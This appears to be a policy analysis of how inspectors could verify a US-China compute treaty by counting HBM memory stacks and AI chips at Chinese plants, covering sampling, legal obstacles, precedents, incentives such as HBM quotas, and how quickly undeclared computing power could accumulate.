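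But a bare HBM stack covers about 120 square millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick. The 9,600 stacks in the detection goal would take up little more than a litre, and would probably fit in a suitcase even in protective trays. Guards at the gate would have to search every bag and every shipment of phone memory. The later New START treaty dropped gate monitoring even for missiles, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. For HBM, inspectors should focus on the bonding machines and testers, which handle every stack.

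### Sampling and teardown

Inspectors can't examine every stack by hand, so they would check a random sample. Baker gives a formula for its size. If M of N recorded items are false, the number of items that inspectors must check to have a probability p of finding at least one is:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

An entry in the plant's records is false if the stack it lists is missing, a dummy, or not what its label says. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive nuclear material. If 9,600 of 960,000 entries were false, inspectors would need to check about 230 stacks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 128 were false, enough for the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e, they would need to check about 17,300. Inspectors could do either number of checks in a year if most were quick. But a sample drawn from the records can't include stacks the plant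 never recorded, so sampling can't replace the counters on the bonding machines.

The IAEA combines rough measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few. The rough measurements detect large amounts missing from one container, while the precise ones detect small amounts missing from many. For HBM, the rough check would be a scan of the serial numbers on whole trays. The precise check would be an electrical test or an X-ray to confirm that a stack contains the declared number of dies. Inspectors would also occasionally cut a stack open. Cutting open all 230 would cost only about $83,000, at the $360 a stack used earlier. At the packaging house, X-rays would show whether a chip labelled as a 950PR had no HBM inside.

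How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a cheat could use the missing stacks or wafers. The IAEA inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The chips made from 9,600 stacks could finish a prohibited training run in 24 days. If packaging and installing them took at least another month, monthly checks of finished stacks would give some warning before the run ended. Wafers entering the HBM line take about five months to become chips, so quarterly checks should be enough for them. Unannounced visits would be useful at both stages. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of its random inspections, but a plant could move a suitcase of HBM in far less time.

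When figures don't match, the IAEA first asks the state to explain. It may then repeat its measurements, sometimes with a process line shut down, or request special access. In theory it can report a state to the UN Security Council merely because it can't verify compliance, though Baker finds that in practice it seems to wait for clearer evidence. A treaty on chips would have to define how large a mismatch is acceptable. The American export rule on HBM allows a 1% mismatch, but 1% of 960,000 stacks is 9,600, the whole amount inspectors would be trying to detect.

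### Destroying the rejects

At a stacking yield of 70%, a plant that makes 960,000 good stacks also makes about 411,000 bad ones. If the plant hid 9,600 good stacks in the reject bins, inspectors who retested about 100 randomly chosen stacks from those bins would have a 90% chance of finding at least one good stack.

That works only while the stacks are still in the bins. The plant should therefore keep every reject under seal until inspectors come and watch a machine grind it up. This is not a big job, since a year's rejects would fill about 50 litres. The plant's engineers will want to examine some failures, so inspectors could release a limited number, recorded by serial number, and ask for the remains afterwards.

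Baker mentions that old AI chips could be stored until they are obsolete instead of being destroyed under supervision. Storage would suit HBM badly, because stored stacks can stay useful. In 2026, Huawei was still building chips with foreign stacks that it had stockpiled by the end of 2024.

### Talking to the workforce

A plant can falsify its records more easily than it can keep all its workers quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate layers of verification, each able in principle to detect a violation on its own. The paper is about companies that develop and run AI, but the methods would transfer easily to a chip plant.

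One proposal would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that nobody could stop them from reporting what they know. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only questions from a narrow, agreed list. At a stacking plant, the questions could be as simple as whether a certain bonding machine ran last Tuesday night or who emptied the reject bin.

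One person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval. Altering the production records for a batch of wafers would probably also involve several people. Baker and colleagues describe both methods as relatively simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness is unclear because a government could involve only a few vetted people in the violation. Workers at CXMT or Tongfu would also be informing on their own government, and a foreign agency's promise of anonymity may not persuade many of them.

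### Inspecting undeclared sites

To look for a hidden packaging line, inspectors would need the right to visit places that China had not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which Wasil and colleagues describe as short-notice visits prompted by a suspected violation. The IAEA has a similar right in countries that have signed an additional protocol.

The IAEA's version has limits that would matter more for chips. At an undeclared location, inspectors start with environmental samples, for example by wiping a surface with a cloth and checking the cloth for nuclear particles. They may look around and use other instruments only if the samples don't resolve the question. The state may also say it cannot provide access, but it must then make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means.

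Inspectors would have to see a room used to mount HBM on interposers while the machines were still in it, because the traces of copper, silicon and solder there would resemble those in many other electronics workshops. Taking samples first makes sense for uranium and plutonium, which are rare, emit radiation and can leave traces after they are removed. With a day's warning, an operator might be able to move a small packaging line and leave an empty clean room, which would prove very little. A treaty on chips should therefore give inspectors immediate visual access and treat a refusal as a violation in itself.

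Inspectors also have to know where to look. According to Baker, the IAEA finds suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies and has no equally thorough method of its own. A shortfall of memory stacks at final test would at least give the treaty body a reason to ask those agencies for help.

### What CXMT and JCET would want to hide

CXMT would want to hide its recipes from inspectors, such as the temperatures, timings and materials it uses to etch vias and join dies. It would also want to hide its yields, which reveal its costs and how far it is behind SK Hynix. Packaging houses such as JCET also hold their customers' chip designs. A list of the plants that supply Huawei would help American officials choose targets for sanctions. Wasil and colleagues count the threat to intellectual property among the main drawbacks of fab inspections.

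Recipes are the easiest to protect, because inspectors can count stacks without knowing how the plant made them. Under "managed access", a plant may cover equipment, switch off screens and choose the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. Similarly, under the START I nuclear treaty, the host country escorted inspectors throughout, controlled their travel, supplied some of their equipment and checked the rest. At a stacking plant, inspectors would have to enter the etching hall for the baseline visit, but the machines there could stay covered while they counted them. On routine visits, inspectors could mostly keep to the bonding machines, the testers and the storeroom.

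Yields are harder to hide, because anyone who knows how many stacks passed and failed also knows the yield. A sealed computer could solve this. Baker and colleagues propose checking AI models with similar secure machines, which take in a lot of sensitive data but can release only a small amount, such as a finding that a company has complied. In a chip plant, the counters and testers would send their data to the sealed computer. Inspectors would learn whether the account for each batch balanced, and would see the underlying figures only if it didn't.

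A simpler version needs no special hardware. CXMT could deposit an encrypted record of each batch on the day it finished the batch, and hand over the keys only for batches that inspectors picked at random. CXMT would reveal only a small share of its yields, and it couldn't rewrite any record after learning which batches the inspectors had picked.

Both sides would need to trust the instruments. CXMT might suspect a hidden transmitter, and inspectors might suspect that CXMT had altered the count. To address both concerns, inspectors could deliver ten identical counters and let CXMT choose some to take apart before both sides seal the others in place.

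Customers' names could appear in the records as codes that only the treaty body can read. This would protect CXMT from its competitors, but not from a leak within the treaty body. China may therefore prefer inspectors from countries that neither make HBM nor impose sanctions. But inspectors without highly specialised knowledge may miss violations in a chip plant, as Wasil and colleagues note. Most people who know how to mass-produce HBM learned it at SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, which are CXMT's competitors. As a compromise, inspectors from third countries could do the counting, while a few HBM specialists outside the plant examine unexplained results with the company names removed.

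### How feasible do researchers think this is?

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of physically inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "High", meaning they know of no major technological hurdle. They estimate that such a system, including human inspectors, cameras and employee interviews, would take less than a year to design and put in place. All their ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so "High" does not measure whether a government would agree. They call their assumptions very optimistic and describe the ratings as quick estimates in which they mostly have low confidence.

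It seems realistic to place inspectors with cameras and seals in an HBM plant in less than a year, but installing counters and sealed computers that both sides trust would probably take longer. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years for gate monitoring even at data centres, where far fewer goods go in and out.

Wasil and colleagues rate verification methods by how much research they still need, drawing on published work and informal interviews with experts. They reason that the expertise for fab inspections exists, but someone has to decide what standards to require. For HBM, those standards would include how much mismatch is acceptable and what counts as a failed stack. Neither paper's rating is based on a trial inspection of a chip plant.

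Baker and colleagues, drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, are more sceptical about some of the same tools in data centres. They class cameras, design checks and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements, because they are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade even when done well. Their criticism applies to part of the scheme described here, since a camera in CXMT's storeroom can't show a packaging line in another city. It applies less to the count at final test, which doesn't depend on finding the packaging line.

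### A rough estimate of the effort

There are few enough plants to inspect thoroughly. The estimate below counts the Chinese plants named earlier that could be operating by about 2029, including CXMT's three planned DRAM plants and one assumed packaging site for Huawei. It leaves out SMIC. The visit frequencies follow the OPCW's practice of inspecting riskier sites more intensively. The team sizes are assumptions, except those for annual inventories, which are the IAEA's figures for large nuclear plants.

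| Task | Sites | Visits a year | Inspectors and days per visit | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacking plants, monthly | 5 | 60 | 6 for 3 days | 1,080 |
| AI chip packaging plants, monthly | 7 | 84 | 4 for 3 days | 1,008 |
| DRAM plants, quarterly | 9 | 36 | 6 for 4 days | 864 |
| Annual inventory at every site | 21 | 21 | 10 for 10 days | 2,100 |
| Challenge inspections | Not fixed | 10 | 8 for 4 days | 320 |
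| Total | 21 | 211 | | 5,372 |

If each inspector spent 100 days a year inside plants, the work would take about 54 inspectors, plus analysts and technicians. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, nearly 14 times the 211 needed here. Its budget is roughly $52,000 per inspection, and at that rate 211 inspections would cost $11 million. Inspecting chip plants would probably cost more because of the instruments, but even ten times as much would be under 5% of the $2.4 billion that CXMT's parent company committed to the Shanghai packaging plant.

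Baker similarly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI chips in data centres would be lower than or roughly similar to that of nuclear inspections, meaning less than ten times as high. He assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

The number of packaging sites is the least certain part of the estimate. China has many packaging firms, and Huawei may use several that nobody has named. Each additional site would require 12 monthly visits and an annual inventory, which total 244 person-days, or two or three more inspectors.

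## Would China accept inspections, and on what terms?

China would probably refuse to let inspectors into its memory and packaging plants while the United States uses export controls to hold those plants back. It might agree if the treaty also opened American, Korean and Taiwanese plants and offered something China wants, such as protection from new sanctions or access to foreign HBM. China has admitted foreign inspectors before, including Americans, but never to count the whole output of a strategic industry. The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, but apparently haven't raised chip plants in public.

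### What China would risk

Several of the firms that inspectors would visit are already on the Entity List, the US government's list of companies that suppliers need a licence to sell to. The United States added the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, Huawei in 2019, SJ Semiconductor in 2020, YMTC in 2022 and SwaySure in 2024. After Jinhua's listing, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers and the company had to shelve mass production.

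An inspector's inventory of a stacking line would show which foreign machines the plant still depends on. Some of those machines face no controls today, and the inventory would help American officials decide which to restrict next. Revealing CXMT's yields would also be awkward for China, because high yields would be an argument for tighter controls and low yields would suggest that the existing controls work.

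American supporters of AI talks have given China some reason to worry that the United States would use inspections to gather intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Inspections would give Washington far more insight than talks do.

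China officially opposes export controls, but its position leaves room for an agreement. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for international cooperation on AI risks and opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese negotiators could cite that text to support a treaty that binds all parties equally and to oppose one that leaves the export controls in place.

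### What Chinese law forbids

Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to get government approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies. For a serious breach, regulators can fine a company up to 5 million yuan and revoke its business licence. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science, technology and economic development, so officials could classify a plant's yields or customer list.

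Workers have more to fear from the Counter-Espionage Law, which a 2023 revision extended beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. An engineer who told a foreign inspector which bonding machines ran last week could fear prosecution. Packaging houses also have to worry about Article 12 of the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids organisations to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies and lets the injured company sue. If a packaging house gave inspectors its customer list and sanctions followed, a customer might try to sue it under that article.

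These laws would stop CXMT from admitting inspectors on its own initiative, but the Chinese government could still order it to. Article 36 itself requires the authorities to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A compute treaty would therefore need a Chinese implementing law that approved the agreed data transfers in advance and protected workers who answered inspectors' questions.

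Chinese AI companies are used to inspection by their own government. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can examine an AI company's training data and algorithms, but current rules give independent outsiders no continuing role inside the company's laboratories. Chinese officials would probably want to accompany foreign inspectors everywhere, as they have in the past.

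### Auditors and buyers of American goods

China gave way most clearly on inspections of its accounting firms. A 2002 American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. China refused these inspections for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Article 177 of its revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, also bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence in China directly. In December 2020 Congress threatened to end American trading in a company's shares if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three consecutive years. Well over a hundred Chinese companies faced that ban.

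The US audit oversight board and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview staff. China's securities regulator, however, said the Americans would receive the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. More than 30 of the board's employees spent September to November in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. China continued the arrangement even after the board fined three firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7.9 million in November 2023.

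So China gave in to a firm American deadline, despite a law that seemed to rule out the concession. But two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would eventually put their audits beyond the board's reach. A compute treaty could not let Huawei or CXMT leave in the same way. A competitor could also learn much less from audit papers than from a tour of an HBM line.

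American end-use checks are closer to inspections of chip plants. Under a 2004 understanding, American officials may visit Chinese buyers of controlled goods to check that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends staff with the American officials. The ministry often delayed visits, so on 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department set a deadline. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the department could put the buyer on the Unverified List, which makes it harder to export American goods to that buyer. After another 60 days, it could put the buyer on the Entity List. On the day it set the deadline, the department added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List.

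China then allowed more checks, and by mid-December the department had removed about two dozen of the organisations. But that same week the department moved YMTC, one of the 31, to the Entity List for a separate reason, that its products might reach Huawei. CXMT could reasonably conclude that the Chinese government's cooperation does not protect a memory maker. End-use checks are also much narrower than a treaty needs, because officials look for particular American goods and don't count what the plant makes.

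### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for the inspections themselves. China joined as an original member in 1997, declared its former weapons facilities and very large civilian chemical industry, and has since received hundreds of inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's international inspectors visit working commercial plants that have trade secrets to protect. Some visits directly benefit China because the inspectors oversee the destruction of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there during the Second World War.

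The convention restricts members' trade in listed chemicals with non-members, so staying out would have hurt Chinese exporters, although nobody threatened China with a deadline. A compute treaty could likewise restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools to non-members. The threat would be weaker, since the United States already restricts many of these sales to China.

Chemical inspectors, however, mainly check that a plant isn't making something forbidden. HBM is legal, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of it. The convention's challenge inspections are also untested, because no member has ever requested one. China was wary of them during the negotiations, and it had a bitter experience with a search in 1993. The United States had accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually allowed a search in a Saudi port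 with American experts present. They found none of the chemicals, and the United States declined to apologise. A search for a hidden packaging line would probably also begin with a tip from American intelligence.

China's nuclear safeguards agreement is a much poorer model. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China has no duty to accept IAEA safeguards, but it agreed to some voluntarily. It joined the agency in 1984, when it wanted foreign reactors and technology, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1989. China offers a list of civilian facilities, the IAEA selects a few, and China may remove a facility from the list. The selected facilities include an enrichment plant built with Russian centrifuges. China's additional protocol, in force since 2002, mostly covers its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

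If China could choose which plants were inspected under a compute treaty, it could offer CXMT's and leave out Huawei's packaging sites. Voluntary reporting can also stop. China used to publish its stocks of civilian plutonium each year under a separate arrangement, but stopped after 2017.

### Opening allied plants as well

Reciprocal inspections would give China a count of US chips, which it can't easily get otherwise. Nvidia's output is much larger than Huawei's, so Chinese officials have more foreign computing power to worry about than American officials do. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, argues more generally that verification would let the two countries cooperate on more risks, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

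South Korea would find this hard to accept. Its prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM technology to CXMT, and SK Hynix is unlikely to welcome a Chinese memory engineer onto its HBM lines. CXMT has far more to learn from SK Hynix than the reverse. International inspectors who count stacks without seeing process recipes, as described in the previous section, would reduce the problem for both companies.

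Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and would object to its signing the treaty as a state, while Taipei would be unlikely to admit inspectors sent by Beijing. The three-way arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan suggests that the island could be inspected without signing as a state. A similar arrangement would work for chips only if Beijing trusted the treaty body's staff to count them on its behalf.

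The United States would also have to give up some privileges it claims under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American law implementing that treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If China claimed the same right of refusal for its chip plants, challenge inspections would be nearly worthless.

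### A ban on using findings for sanctions

China would surely ask for a promise that inspection findings will not be used to set export controls. The treaty body could keep names and yields confidential, but some American officials would have to see evidence of a violation to respond to it, and they could not disregard that evidence when they next revised the Entity List. If the United States then sanctioned a declared plant, it could say that the information came from somewhere else, and China could not check.

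A standstill would be easier to enforce. The United States would agree not to add a declared plant to its lists, or tighten controls on the plant's existing tools, as long as the treaty body certified the plant's accounts. Because the lists and rules are public, China would know at once if Washington broke the promise. But the United States would lose the freedom to punish the plant for something unrelated to the treaty, such as supplying the Chinese army. Congress could override the promise with a new law unless the standstill was part of a ratified treaty.

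### Selling HBM in return for access

In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its HBM controls as part of a trade deal. Huawei's reported plan to build the Ascend 960DT largely with Korean memory suggests that China still has demand for foreign HBM. A treaty could offer declared packaging houses a yearly quota of HBM stacks from allied countries if China admits inspectors to every plant that makes HBM or assembles AI chips.

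Relief would make Chinese production more visible but also larger. Huawei has plenty of logic dies, so almost every extra HBM stack would go into an extra chip. Each Ascend 950DT uses four stacks and one package in five fails, so a quota of a million stacks would yield 200,000 chips, or 101,000 H100e. Chinese HBM supports an estimated 157,000 H100e in 2026, all unmonitored. The quota would raise the total to 258,000 H100e, but if inspectors missed 5% of it, only about 13,000 H100e would be unmonitored.

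The danger is that China takes the memory and later expels the inspectors. Let T be total output under the deal and q the chance that the deal collapses and all of the year's chips leave monitoring. Then:

expected unmonitored output = T × (0.05 + 0.95 × q)

The deal reduces unmonitored computing power as long as this is below 157,000 H100e. The last column of the table gives the value of q at which the benefit disappears.

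| Allied HBM stacks sold in a year | Total output, H100e | Unmonitored if the deal holds | Break-even chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 258,000 | 13,000 | 59% |
| 3 million | 460,000 | 23,000 | 31% |
| 5 million | 662,000 | 33,000 | 20% |

The 5% is only an assumption, and the table leaves out the 950PR, which needs no HBM. But the table suggests that a small quota would be worth offering even to a government that Washington distrusts, and that a large one would require much more trust. Selling the stacks in quarterly instalments, each after a clean inspection, would limit the loss further. China would have to use the stacks as they arrived, because a growing stockpile would show up in the material balance.

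Relief on tools would be much riskier than relief on HBM. A packaging house soon runs out of foreign HBM if its supply is cut off, but a bonding machine can keep making HBM stacks for years after the inspectors have left.

Supporters of the export controls would object to selling China more advanced HBM even if inspectors found every chip. When the *Financial Times* reported China's request, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that such sales would amount to helping Huawei replace Nvidia. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a similar view of the wider contest. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. On this view, monitoring Huawei's Ascend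 chips doesn't remove the objection to China having more of them. The objection would be somewhat weaker under a strict treaty, since neither country could use its chips to train a more powerful model, but China could still use them to run existing models for its army or its companies.

Other analysts think the controls do more harm than good. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that the restrictions were driving China to build its own supply chain and that the two countries should cooperate on AI safety. If they are right, the controls are gradually creating production that can't be counted from allied records. Relief from the controls would also be worth less to China each year as CXMT improves, which is a reason to make the trade early.

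Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes pressure instead of relief. He argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that slows both countries. The audit agreement partly supports him, because a credible threat produced access within two years. But Chinese companies then had American listings to lose. The United States has already cut off most HBM sales to China, so it can only offer to restore them or threaten something else.

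Finished chips would be safer to offer than HBM, since they have allied serial numbers and add nothing to Huawei's production. But China doesn't seem to want them enough to accept inspections in return. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, as they tried to build their own supply. Washington also gave up some of this leverage by licensing the H200 without asking for access to Chinese plants. President Trump has suggested that the more powerful Blackwell could follow in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

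### What the AI dialogue has covered so far

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, as China's Foreign Ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). AI came up again on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives no details, but the choice of negotiators is encouraging for a deal that trades HBM for access, because the two men can discuss AI and tariffs together. Diplomats had led China's side of the earlier AI talks, with the industry ministry in a supporting role, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as treating those talks partly as a way to stabilise relations.

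At the Washington summit a few days later, the two presidents established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these commitments seventh among eight outcomes, none of which concerns verification or chip production. The White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI".

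Under an incident channel, each government would choose what to report, and neither would have a right to inspect the other's plants or laboratories. Setting one up could still build useful habits. Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. A declaration of HBM stocks would need similar reporting rules and agreements.

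Bessent set out the plans for November in a speech on the 10th. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By late November, neither seemed to have reported a separate session of the dialogue.

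Around the Shenzhen meeting, chips came up mainly as a Chinese grievance about US restrictions. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks to Xi, and China's account of the meeting did not include them.

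Chinese scholars are more hopeful about talks than about anything as specific as inspections. A paper on the website of CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that China has repeatedly shown it is open to international dialogue on AI safety. McGuire, who favours strict controls, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump's position is another obstacle, since he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Shenzhen summit. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Any exchange of HBM for access would therefore have to compete with tariffs and farm purchases for their attention.

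## How fast could unmonitored computing power grow without Chinese cooperation?

If every Huawei chip with Chinese HBM escaped monitoring, unmonitored computing power would reach 100,000 H100e in about ten months at the 2026 production rate, or about five weeks at the 2028 rate. If only 5% of the chips escaped, it would take two years at the 2028 rate. At the 2030 rate in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, it would take two or three days if all the chips escaped and six to nine weeks if 5% did. Outsiders without access to the plants would usually learn of the missing chips months late, if at all.

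### Outside, closed or gone

China could stay outside the treaty. It could also join but keep its memory and packaging plants closed to inspectors, or join, build up its industry legally and then leave.

If China stayed outside the treaty, nobody would monitor any of its chips, wherever their memory came from. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, a rate at which China would pass 100,000 in six weeks with no need for secrecy. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would refuse nearly all sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders, and could also stop outsiders from renting chips abroad. That would cut China off from foreign HBM, but Huawei can make roughly 500,000 H100e a year without it. Members would also be limiting their own AI development while China was not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest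 Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

If China joined the treaty but closed its plants to inspectors, they could visit Chinese data centres, but nobody would count the HBM stacks leaving CXMT or the chips leaving the packaging houses. China could then declare far fewer chips than it had made without raising suspicion. Outside evidence suggests that China's 2026 output with Chinese HBM could be anywhere from 90,000 to 160,000 H100e. If China made 160,000 and declared 90,000, the declaration would be within that range, but 44% of the output would be undeclared. A diverted share of 5% is therefore a conservative assumption for closed plants, and is closer to what might be diverted despite inspectors who had access to the plants.

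Scher and colleagues call it "especially concerning" if a country joins, builds up an AI chip supply chain as a member and then withdraws. They reason that chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer. Their draft therefore restricts chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. Any sale of these machines, even between two companies in the same country, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. The United States could veto a Chinese toolmaker's sale to CXMT, and China could veto a sale to TSMC. The council could also cap each year's chip production. These rules would slow the growth of China's industry but would not remove the machines it already had.

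A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would hand over its AI chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. If China complied, it would lose the chip industry it wanted to use after leaving. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Their stronger options include kill switches that let each side shut off the other's data centres, and chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Both could disable chips made under the treaty, but once China had left, Huawei could make new chips without these controls.

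### The timing calculation

The time needed to gather a given amount of unmonitored computing power is:

time = (target − hidden stock) ÷ (yearly output × share diverted) + start-up delay

A target of 100,000 H100e is far more than a state would need to break the draft treaty's training limit. At 40% of peak 16-bit performance, that many chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about a month. With no hidden stock and no delay, Huawei's 2026 output of 121,000 H100e using Chinese HBM would reach the target in about ten months (100,000 ÷ 121,000 = 0.83 years).

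The table repeats the calculation for later years and for a smaller target of 1,210 H100e, enough to finish a run at the limit in 24 days.

| Huawei's yearly output on Chinese HBM | 100,000 H100e, all output diverted | 100,000 H100e, 5% diverted | 1,210 H100e, 5% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121,000 H100e (2026) | 10 months | 16.5 years | 10 weeks |
| About 1 million H100e (2028) | 5 weeks | 2 years | 9 days |
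| 12 to 18 million H100e (2030, optimistic) | 2 to 3 days | 6 to 9 weeks | 12 to 18 hours |

The 16.5-year figure is misleading because it assumes that production never grows. Suppose China began diverting 5% in January 2027 and Huawei's output grew by a constant percentage each year between Epoch AI's estimates, with 15 million H100e as the figure for 2030. The hidden chips would then reach 100,000 H100e in the first half of 2029.

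The table also leaves out the Ascend 950PR, which probably contains no HBM. Including it would raise Huawei's 2026 output without allied memory to about 500,000 H100e and shorten the ten months to about ten weeks.

At first, hidden stock could matter more than new production. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If even the lower number stayed undeclared, China would have its 100,000 H100e on the treaty's first day. A million smuggled H100s would equal more than eight years of Huawei's output on Chinese HBM at the 2026 rate, one year's at the 2028 rate, and three or four weeks' in the optimistic 2030 scenario. A treaty that began soon would therefore depend mostly on finding existing chips, but counting new ones would become much more important if it lasted into the 2030s.

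Hidden stock would also matter if China withdrew from the treaty. If it left at the end of 2028, it would already have well over a million H100e in declared data centres, so it would pass 100,000 H100e immediately. The production rate would matter if other countries then disabled those data centres, which the draft permits as a last resort. China could replace 100,000 H100e in ten months at the 2026 rate. At the 2028 rate it would need only five weeks, so disabling the data centres would gain little time if the factories kept running.

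Scher and colleagues considered eliminating the chips and their supply chain altogether. A country that broke the rules might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided that the extra time did not clearly justify this step, because they think it feasible to track chips and check how their owners use them. That reasoning is much weaker if China's plants stay closed to monitoring.

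### When the five-month production lag applies

A memory wafer takes about five months to become a finished AI chip. This delay applies if China has to start new wafers for the diverted chips, for example because inspectors have accounted for everything already in production, or because CXMT is converting an ordinary DRAM line. Including this delay, diverting all of Huawei's output would produce 100,000 H100e in 15 months at the 2026 rate, about six months at the 2028 rate, and five months and a few days in the optimistic 2030 scenario.

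There would be no delay if the production line were already full when China withdrew, because wafers, HBM stacks and partly assembled chips would be at every stage and finished chips would keep coming out. Without starting any new wafers, China could complete five months' production. That is about 50,000 H100e at a constant 2026 rate, or about 400,000 at the 2028 rate, which is four times the target.

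Secret diversion would usually fall between these two extremes. If CXMT took finished stacks off an existing line, packaging and installing them might take a month or two. China would also need somewhere to run the chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100e draws about 100 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, and building one in secret could take longer than making the chips. A country that had openly withdrawn could use its existing data centres.

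### What outsiders could learn without access

The draft treaty would let members monitor each other with satellites and other intelligence methods, and would forbid them from deliberately hiding anything from that monitoring. Satellite images would show a new memory plant long before it produced anything. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT's Shanghai DRAM plant should have two to three times the capacity of its Hefei base, which makes the site too large to hide. Analysts could estimate the plant's maximum wafer capacity from its floor area, but not how many wafers became HBM. CXMT devotes about 9% of its capacity to HBM, so an estimate based on the buildings alone could be ten times too high.

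Company filings, published about a month after each quarter ends, put an upper limit on estimates of CXMT's HBM sales, but they have become less useful as CXMT has grown. For 2025, the limit was about $86 million, or 1% of revenue. CXMT has since listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, and Tom's Hardware gives its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $40 billion. One percent of that is $400 million, which at $360 a stack could cover 1.1 million HBM stacks, enough for Ascend 950DTs totaling about 112,000 H100e. The number of stacks would be lower if CXMT charged more. Diverted stacks might not appear as sales at all.

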